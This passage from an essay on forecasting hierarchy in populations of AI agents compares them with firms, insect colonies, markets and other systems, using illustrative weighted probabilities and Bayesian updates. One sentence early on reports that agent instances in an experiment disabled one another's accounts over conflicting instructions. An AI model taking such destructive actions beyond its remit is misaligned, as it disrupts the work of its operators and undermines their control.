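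Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that some findings about human groups also apply to groups of AI agents. Difficult problems have many approaches that look promising but lead nowhere. Doctors, for instance, long blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, while a few dissenters kept pursuing the correct idea that bacteria cause them. A group whose members think differently is less likely to give up on the right approach too early. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that this explanation doesn't depend on the members being human.

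They are less convincing when they suggest that teams of AI agents avoid the friction of human teams because differences in architecture or training don't cause personal tension. The three instances in Anthropic's programming-language experiment had no such differences, but they still disabled one another's accounts because their instructions conflicted. A forecaster therefore has to check each borrowed finding separately, even when several come from the same source.

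Another response is to study the comparisons themselves. An economist can describe an ant colony as a market in which scent trails act as prices, a biologist can describe it as one organism, and a cognitive scientist can describe it as a system that processes information. Supporters of a "phylogeny of agents" want to trace how different fields developed such descriptions, much as biologists trace the ancestry of species. They hope this will show which descriptions are compatible.

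A critic objected that a family tree of ideas would classify ways of thinking about agents, not the agents themselves, since ants behave the same way whichever expert is watching. Supporters replied that the descriptions survive because they help people predict what colonies do. The critic is right that forecasters can't use the tree to predict what agents will do, but they could use it to avoid counting two comparisons from the same theory as independent evidence, even if the comparisons have different names.

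### The five comparisons side by side

| Feature | Human firm | Insect colony | Microbial consortium | Market | Software ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sharing | Partial, since employees have interests of their own | High | None | None needed | Packages have no goals |
| Member similarity | Low | High | Low between species | Low | Low, but packages share components |
| Unit of selection | The firm | Mostly the colony | Cells and their descendants | The single trader | The single package |
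| Communication cost | High for complex knowledge | Low, for simple signals | Low, for a few chemical effects | Low for prices | Low, in fixed formats |
| Enforcement | Owners and managers assign work and dismiss people | Workers police one another | Nobody assigns work, but rivals can poison one another | Courts and market rules | Operators can remove packages but don't assign work |
| Entry and exit | Slow | Weeks to raise a worker | Fast | Varies, often easy | Minutes |

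The column that fits best depends on the population of AI agents. For example, a population of 1,000 agents with a single owner can differ completely from one with 1,000 owners in goal sharing, selection and enforcement.

### A forecast for 1,000 agents with one owner

Suppose a company starts 1,000 instances of one model on a single large task, with a shared memory that all of them can read and edit. It appoints no managers. Will the agents have a stable hierarchy after a week? To make the forecast checkable, "stable hierarchy" means that both of these are true at the end of day seven:

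- In the last two days, the agents took at least half of their new tasks from other agents, whether or not anyone paid for the work.
- At least five of the ten agents that assigned the most work on day five were still in the top ten on day seven.

The scores, weights and probabilities below are illustrative. A score of 2 means a comparison closely matches this population on a feature, 1 means a partial match and 0 means a poor one. The last column, p, is the probability of a stable hierarchy if the causes at work in that comparison are the ones that matter here.

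| Illustrative scores | Goals | Similarity | Selection | Communication | Enforcement | Entry and exit | Total | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human firm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 70% |
| Insect colony | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10% |
| Microbial consortium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Market | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Excluded |
| Software ecosystem | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | None |

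The forecast excludes two comparisons despite their scores. A market is the wrong model, however well it matches on other features, because trade requires separate owners or budgets, which these agents lack. An ecosystem of software packages gives no value of p for hierarchy, because packages have no goals. Using 50 percent for the missing value would be a mistake, because it would change the forecast without adding information.

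The p for firms is well below the share of firms that have managers, because identical agents don't need managers to supply missing knowledge, and the owner can replace any agent within minutes.

The combined forecast is

P = Σ w·p,

which means multiplying each comparison's p by its weight w and adding the results. The weight is the comparison's share of the total score. The three remaining totals add up to 13, so

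P = (5/13 × 0.70) + (7/13 × 0.10) + (1/13 × 0.05) ≈ 0.33.

The illustrative forecast is therefore a 33 percent chance of a stable hierarchy. A forecaster could then adjust it for direct evidence. OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which also had one owner, were assigning work to one another within a day, but their leading coordinator soon lost most of its share of assignments. This is a reason to lower the forecast somewhat, perhaps to 25 percent, unless the forecaster already had the July case in mind when choosing 70 percent for firms, in which case lowering it would count the same evidence twice.

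### The same forecast for 1,000 owners

Now suppose 1,000 people each send one agent to a public platform. The agents run on a few widely used models and have separate tasks and memories, but they can message and pay one another. The question and the definition of a stable hierarchy stay the same.

| Illustrative scores | Goals | Similarity | Selection | Communication | Enforcement | Entry and exit | Total | p |
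|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human firm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Excluded |
| Insect colony | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10% |
| Microbial consortium | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5% |
| Market | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 15% |
| Software ecosystem | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | None |

This time the firm drops out, because no employer can tell all the agents what to do. The market's p is above zero because some agents might become contractors that regularly hire others. The totals in use add up to 18, so

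P = (2/18 × 0.10) + (7/18 × 0.05) + (9/18 × 0.15) ≈ 0.11.

Changing the owners, and everything that follows from that, lowers the illustrative forecast from 33 to 11 percent, though the number of agents stays the same.

### How far the answers move

| Change to the illustrative numbers | One owner | 1,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 11% |
| Enforcement and communication count double | 36% | 11% |
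| Equal weights for the three comparisons in use | 28% | 10% |
| Excluded comparison put back (market at 5%, or firm at 70%) | 28% | 17% |
| Software ecosystem added at 50% | 37% | 22% |
| Lower p (firms 50%, or markets 5%) | 25% | 6% |
| Higher p (firms 90%, or markets 30%) | 40% | 18% |
| Only the best-matching comparison | 10% | 15% |

The forecast for 1,000 owners stays low under every change because all the comparisons used suggest that a stable hierarchy is unlikely. The forecast for one owner averages a comparison that makes hierarchy likely with one that makes it very unlikely, so its apparent steadiness, between 25 and 40 percent under most changes, is misleading. Kahneman thought this kind of disagreement called for more thinking.

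The forecast for the one-owner case is unstable under Green and Armstrong's rule of using only the closest analogy. With the original scores, the insect colony is closest and the forecast is 10 percent. Suppose the forecaster counts enforcement and communication double, since hierarchy depends heavily on them, and decides that ants policing one another is nothing like a company's control over its agents. The colony then scores 7 and the firm 8, so the closest-analogy forecast jumps to 70 percent, while the weighted average rises only from 33 to 40 percent. Averaging is safer when two comparisons match about equally well. If one clearly matches better, the experiment gives some reason to rely mostly on that one.

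The formula also works as if exactly one comparison were right and the forecaster didn't know which. But a real population can be partly like a firm and partly like a colony. For example, a few agents might divide up the main parts of a job while the rest coordinate through notes in the shared memory. A reader's comment on *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes machine-learning research in which Monteith and colleagues got better results by weighing blends of models than by weighing single ones. Adding a firm–colony blend to the one-owner forecast, with an illustrative score of 7 and a p of 40 percent, raises the answer only slightly, to 35 percent, but the blend is probably more realistic.

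### The observation that matters most

Early evidence from a population can improve the weights. The forecaster estimates how likely an observation would be under each comparison, multiplies each weight by that likelihood, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

For the population with one owner, suppose the forecaster checks at the end of the first day whether the agents took at least half of their tasks from other agents. As an illustration, say the probability that they did is 80 percent if the firm is the right model and 10 percent if either the colony or the consortium is. If they did, the forecaster multiplies each model's score by its probability, so the firm's score goes from 5 to 4, the colony's from 7 to 0.7 and the consortium's from 1 to 0.1. The scores now total 4.8, and the firm's weight is 4/4.8, or 83 percent.

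The table compares this with two other observations. Specialization has a likelihood of 90 percent for all three reference classes. Duplicated work has a likelihood of 70 percent for firms, 80 percent for colonies and 50 percent for consortia.

| Observation on day one (illustrative) | Firm's weight if yes | Firm's weight if no | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents specialize | 38% | 38% | 33% | 33% |
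| Agents duplicate one another's work | 36% | 44% | 32% | 36% |
| Agents take at least half their tasks from other agents | 83% | 12% | 60% | 17% |

Who assigns the work on day one is by far the most informative of the three. The calculation probably understates its value, because early delegation would make a lasting hierarchy more likely under any comparison, yet the calculation leaves each p unchanged. Specialization is equally likely under all three comparisons, so it has no effect.

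For the population with 1,000 owners, the weights depend most on whether agents start paying one another. Suppose agents have an 80 percent chance of making regular payments on day one if the market is the right model, and a 5 percent chance otherwise. Seeing regular payments would raise the market's weight from 50 to 94 percent, and not seeing them would lower it to 17 percent. Yet the forecast of a stable hierarchy would only rise to 14 percent or fall to 8 percent, because a hierarchy is unlikely under all of these reference classes. Payments would be much more useful for forecasting whether the agents will fix prices.
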